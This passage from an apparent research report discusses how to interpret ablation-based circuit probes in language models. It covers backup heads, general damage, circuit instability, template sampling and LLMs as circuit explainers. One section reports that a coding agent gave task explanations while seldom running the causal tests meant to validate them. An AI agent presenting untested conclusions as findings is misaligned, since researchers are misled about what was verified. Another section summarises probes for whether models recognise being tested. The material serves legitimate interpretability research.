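Backups make the decoy probe's results harder to interpret. If head A and its backup B match the same tokens, a decoy that confuses A will probably confuse B as well. Ablating A alone would then leave much of the excess drop, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the decoy acts through some other pathway. Adding B to the target set solves this, but a researcher who keeps adding heads until the effect appears can make almost any hypothesis succeed. It's safer to find the backups on half of the items and test the enlarged set on the other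 half. The random comparison sets should get the same search for backups.

### General damage can make a false hypothesis look true

Some components matter for almost everything a model does, so ablating them will harm whichever task a researcher happens to be studying. A comparison with random components doesn't rule this out, as Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

The researchers studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours named in the prompt, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP layer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

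For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLP layers. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that the circuit is important for the task, but Li and Subramani also removed the circuits they had found for the other five tasks. With one method of scoring components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other circuits did on average. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

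The random control showed that the components were unusually important, but not that they were important for that task in particular. The crossed design in the last section can detect general damage because it tests both copying and recall under each ablation. Adding a third, unrelated task would make the result harder to explain by a difference in fragility between the tasks.

General damage is a bigger problem for the feed-forward pathway than for attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 were whole MLP layers. But the method may cause part of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, only 26 of which are MLP layers. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components, and one scoring method filled the Gemma circuits almost entirely with MLP layers. Any two such circuits must share most of the model's MLP layers, and too few remain outside a circuit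 to build a properly matched random set.

Ablating individual MLP neurons gave much more specific results. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, except for indirect object identification. This is a good reason for a recall probe to target selected neurons before removing whole layers.

### Other inputs, training runs and models

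The important neurons changed from one example to the next. A task's circuit covered about 89% of the heads and MLP layers that mattered on a typical example, but only about 4% of the neurons. Neurons that explain a failure on one set of facts may therefore have little to do with failures on another, even if the questions look alike. The circuit also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

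Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task much like the one in this report. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should then produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

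The circuits differed between bands and were larger for rarer words. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit generally helped on the other bands too. In the four larger models, the connections most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and they call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". Their test could have missed a real advantage of up to about one to three percentage points.

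A researcher who finds different circuits for common and rare tokens should run each circuit on both kinds of input before claiming two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues used the same kind of test on datasets that might mix mechanisms, and some of their circuits failed to transfer, so the result can support either one mechanism or two. The test should also keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 points in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

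A head may not exist in the same form after retraining. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures, with up to 124 million parameters, many times from different random starting weights. For each head, they searched the same layer of every retrained copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in an early layer but about 0.70 in a middle layer. The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did. Head similarity fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens and rose with weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small.

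These scores may be too high, because taking the best match out of eight or more candidates raises the similarity. Like the induction score, they also don't measure what a head writes. The dip in the middle layers is still a problem for pathway hypotheses, which often involve heads in those layers.

Results also vary between model families. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, ranked the heads that retrieve facts from company filings in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model, ablating the heads found for one extraction task usually harmed performance on the other tasks too. Across models, ablating the heads found for a given task did not consistently harm performance. A claim about a particular head should therefore be limited to the model it was tested in. To support a broader claim, such as that models copy by matching preceding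 tokens, researchers need to repeat the whole procedure in each new model, including the search for the heads.

### Treating prompts as a random sample

The wording of a prompt can determine a result even when the researcher considers it a detail. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows this for readout probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. To build such a probe, researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then take the difference between the two averages. The model's score is how well the resulting direction separates new examples of the two kinds.

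Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. In four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Two published studies disagree about whether the score rises with size, and both of their results fall within this range.

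Correlations over four models can vary widely by chance, and mixed signs would also be expected if size made no difference. But the trend for a given pair of prompts largely reappeared on separate halves of the test items, so the wording had a repeatable effect. A breakdown of the variation in the scores is more informative than the correlations. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation. The usual design, with one pair of prompts, had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 means that a score ranks the models perfectly reliably. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs of prompts would raise it to 0.541.

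Stress probes, like readout probes, use templates chosen from many that would have served equally well. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for other templates, the ones in the probe set are a sample, and the margin of error should reflect that. Noël credits the general point to Clark (1973).

The earlier example had an excess drop of 0.22 over 200 items and an interval of 0.13 to 0.31. Suppose now that the items came from five templates with 40 items each, and that the excess drops for the templates were 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.04. The average is still 0.22. The standard deviation across templates is 0.139, so the standard error is

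$$\frac{0.139}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.062$$

With only five templates, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval becomes 0.22 ± 0.17, or 0.05 to 0.39, about twice as wide as before. The probe still supports an effect for templates of this kind, but the effect's size is very uncertain.

Adding items helps less than adding templates. If the researcher wrote unlimited items for the same five templates, the margin would shrink only to about ±0.12, because the templates would still differ. Spreading the original 200 items over 20 templates would shrink it to about ±0.10, assuming the new templates vary as much as the old ones. The templates should also differ in ways a reader would consider irrelevant to the hypothesis. Nobody can draw a random sample of all possible prompts, but having several people write templates independently comes closer than making small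 edits to one template.

### Agreement between behavioural and internal measures

A researcher might try to strengthen a result by showing that the stress inputs change the model's internal activations as well as its answers. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how far these two changes agree. They used a method called HotFlip to replace up to 30% of a text's tokens with ones chosen to raise the model's loss. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

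HotFlip disrupted GPT-2 more than random tokens did on all four measures. The average loss was 11.0 with HotFlip and 8.5 with random tokens. HotFlip also changed the generated text more, made the hidden states less similar to the originals, and raised their estimated number of dimensions further. The higher loss was expected, since HotFlip chooses tokens to increase it, but the method doesn't directly optimise the other three measures.

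Chan and colleagues treat the agreement as supporting evidence of disruption, not as proof of a unique mechanism. They are right to, because many mechanisms would produce the same pattern. The hidden states would change and the output would get worse if attention heads read from the wrong positions, or if the MLP layers received combinations of words that they couldn't process well. Measures can also agree because they share a flaw, such as a mismatch between token positions.

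Their results for individual heads call for similar caution. They gave each head a *copying score*, which measures whether the head tends to raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. After random substitutions, patching a head's clean output into the disrupted run repaired more of the loss for heads with high copying scores. The rank correlation was 0.76 across GPT-2's 144 heads, and 0.73 after accounting for layer and the size of the head's weights. Heads with high copying scores may simply have more influence on the output in general, so the correlation doesn't establish that the substitutions mainly damage copying. Induction scores had a slightly negative correlation with repair (−0.15), which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on copying by matching.

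An internal measure is most informative when rival explanations predict different values for it. For the decoy probe, a researcher could measure how much attention the named heads give to "9pb" and how much they add to its logit. Both should be higher in the stress prompts than in the controls, which also contain "9pb". A larger shift in the hidden states under the stress prompts would fit almost any explanation.

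### Models with a known mechanism

One way to check a method is to try it on a model whose mechanism is already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes Tracr, a tool that turns programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the resulting model, an MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

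Tracr compiles programs into transformers whose weights look nothing like those of a trained model. InterpBench is a collection of more ordinary transformers, trained using Tracr models as guides. The training requires that swapping an activation in a chosen component has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. It also penalises contributions from all other components.

A probe designer could run the complete procedure, including inputs, ablations and random comparisons, on many models of this kind and count how often it identifies the wrong pathway. Makou and colleagues did something similar. They trained small transformers in which one cue means "copy the token that followed this one earlier" and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the circuit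 method detected the difference. The two rules are close to the contrast between copying and recall, so this success makes their negative result for word frequency more credible.

Success on constructed models is still only a minimum requirement. A procedure could work nearly every time on InterpBench and fail on Llama. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have two components on average and at most ten. The penalty on components outside the circuit should also remove most backups and most mechanisms that many tasks share, the two features that make ablations misleading in trained models.

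### Language models as circuit explainers

Khan and colleagues' benchmark tests whether language models can explain a circuit that has already been located. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components. For each component, a language model examined the activations, proposed a role, designed an intervention to test the proposal, and wrote and ran the code. If the test refuted the proposal, the model could try again, with up to three attempts in total. It then chose one of five labels for the component and finally described the whole task.

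Human raters judged the test plans on a subset of 17 components. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Component labels correct | Task descriptions correct | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
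| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 67% | 25% | not tested |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time.

The three proprietary models' hypotheses about a component's role nearly always followed from their observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Validation was less reliable. Some plans tested only part of the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the plan never tested the combining, which an MLP layer can't do without help from attention. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed to run.

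An agent can explain a task correctly without having tested its explanation. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their fixed-step procedure with Claude Code, a general coding agent that worked without those steps. Both described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 4 cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Anyone who uses an agent to run stress probes should check the record of interventions as well as the conclusion.

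The Llama results show the limit of constructed models. Gemini correctly described the most tasks on the benchmark but correctly explained only one of the ten Llama components. It often treated logit lens signals as causal, although interventions showed that the components had little effect. The Llama circuit also includes backup heads. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is large enough to show that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good explanations of a trained model.

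### Small open models and closed ones

The evidence in this section comes from fairly small models with public weights:

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Quirke | Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral | 7 to 8 billion |
| Li and Subramani | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 2 to 4 billion |
| Makou and colleagues | Pythia | 70 million to 1.4 billion |
| Bali and colleagues | GPT-style models trained for the study | 7 to 124 million |
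| Anand and colleagues | Three open instruction-tuned models | 7 to 8 billion |
| Noël | Mainly Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen2.5 | 124 million to 1.5 billion |
| Khan and colleagues | Constructed models, Llama 3 | Up to 8 billion |

Larger models may have more backups, as Rivière and Trott suggested when comparing two sizes of Pythia, but these studies don't establish how self-repair changes with scale. Quirke tested no models trained specifically for reasoning. Such a model can write out the string or the missing fact in its reasoning before it answers, so its final answer may depend on the pathways quite differently.

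On a closed model, an outside researcher can run the base, stress and control prompts, calculate the excess drop in accuracy and count the kinds of error. If the provider reveals log-probabilities for both candidate answers, the researcher can also calculate the logit difference. But without the weights and activations, the researcher can't ablate a head, patch an activation, look for backups or measure general damage. The training data is usually secret, so the researcher can only roughly estimate how rare a fact is. The provider may also change the model between two runs.

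Researchers without access to a closed model's internals could show that decoys with the same preceding tokens harm its performance more than unrelated strings do. Concluding that the harm passes through attention heads would be a weak extrapolation from open models, because the heads differ so much even among open models of similar size. The developer could test this by intervening on the heads, but other researchers would need the same access to check the results.
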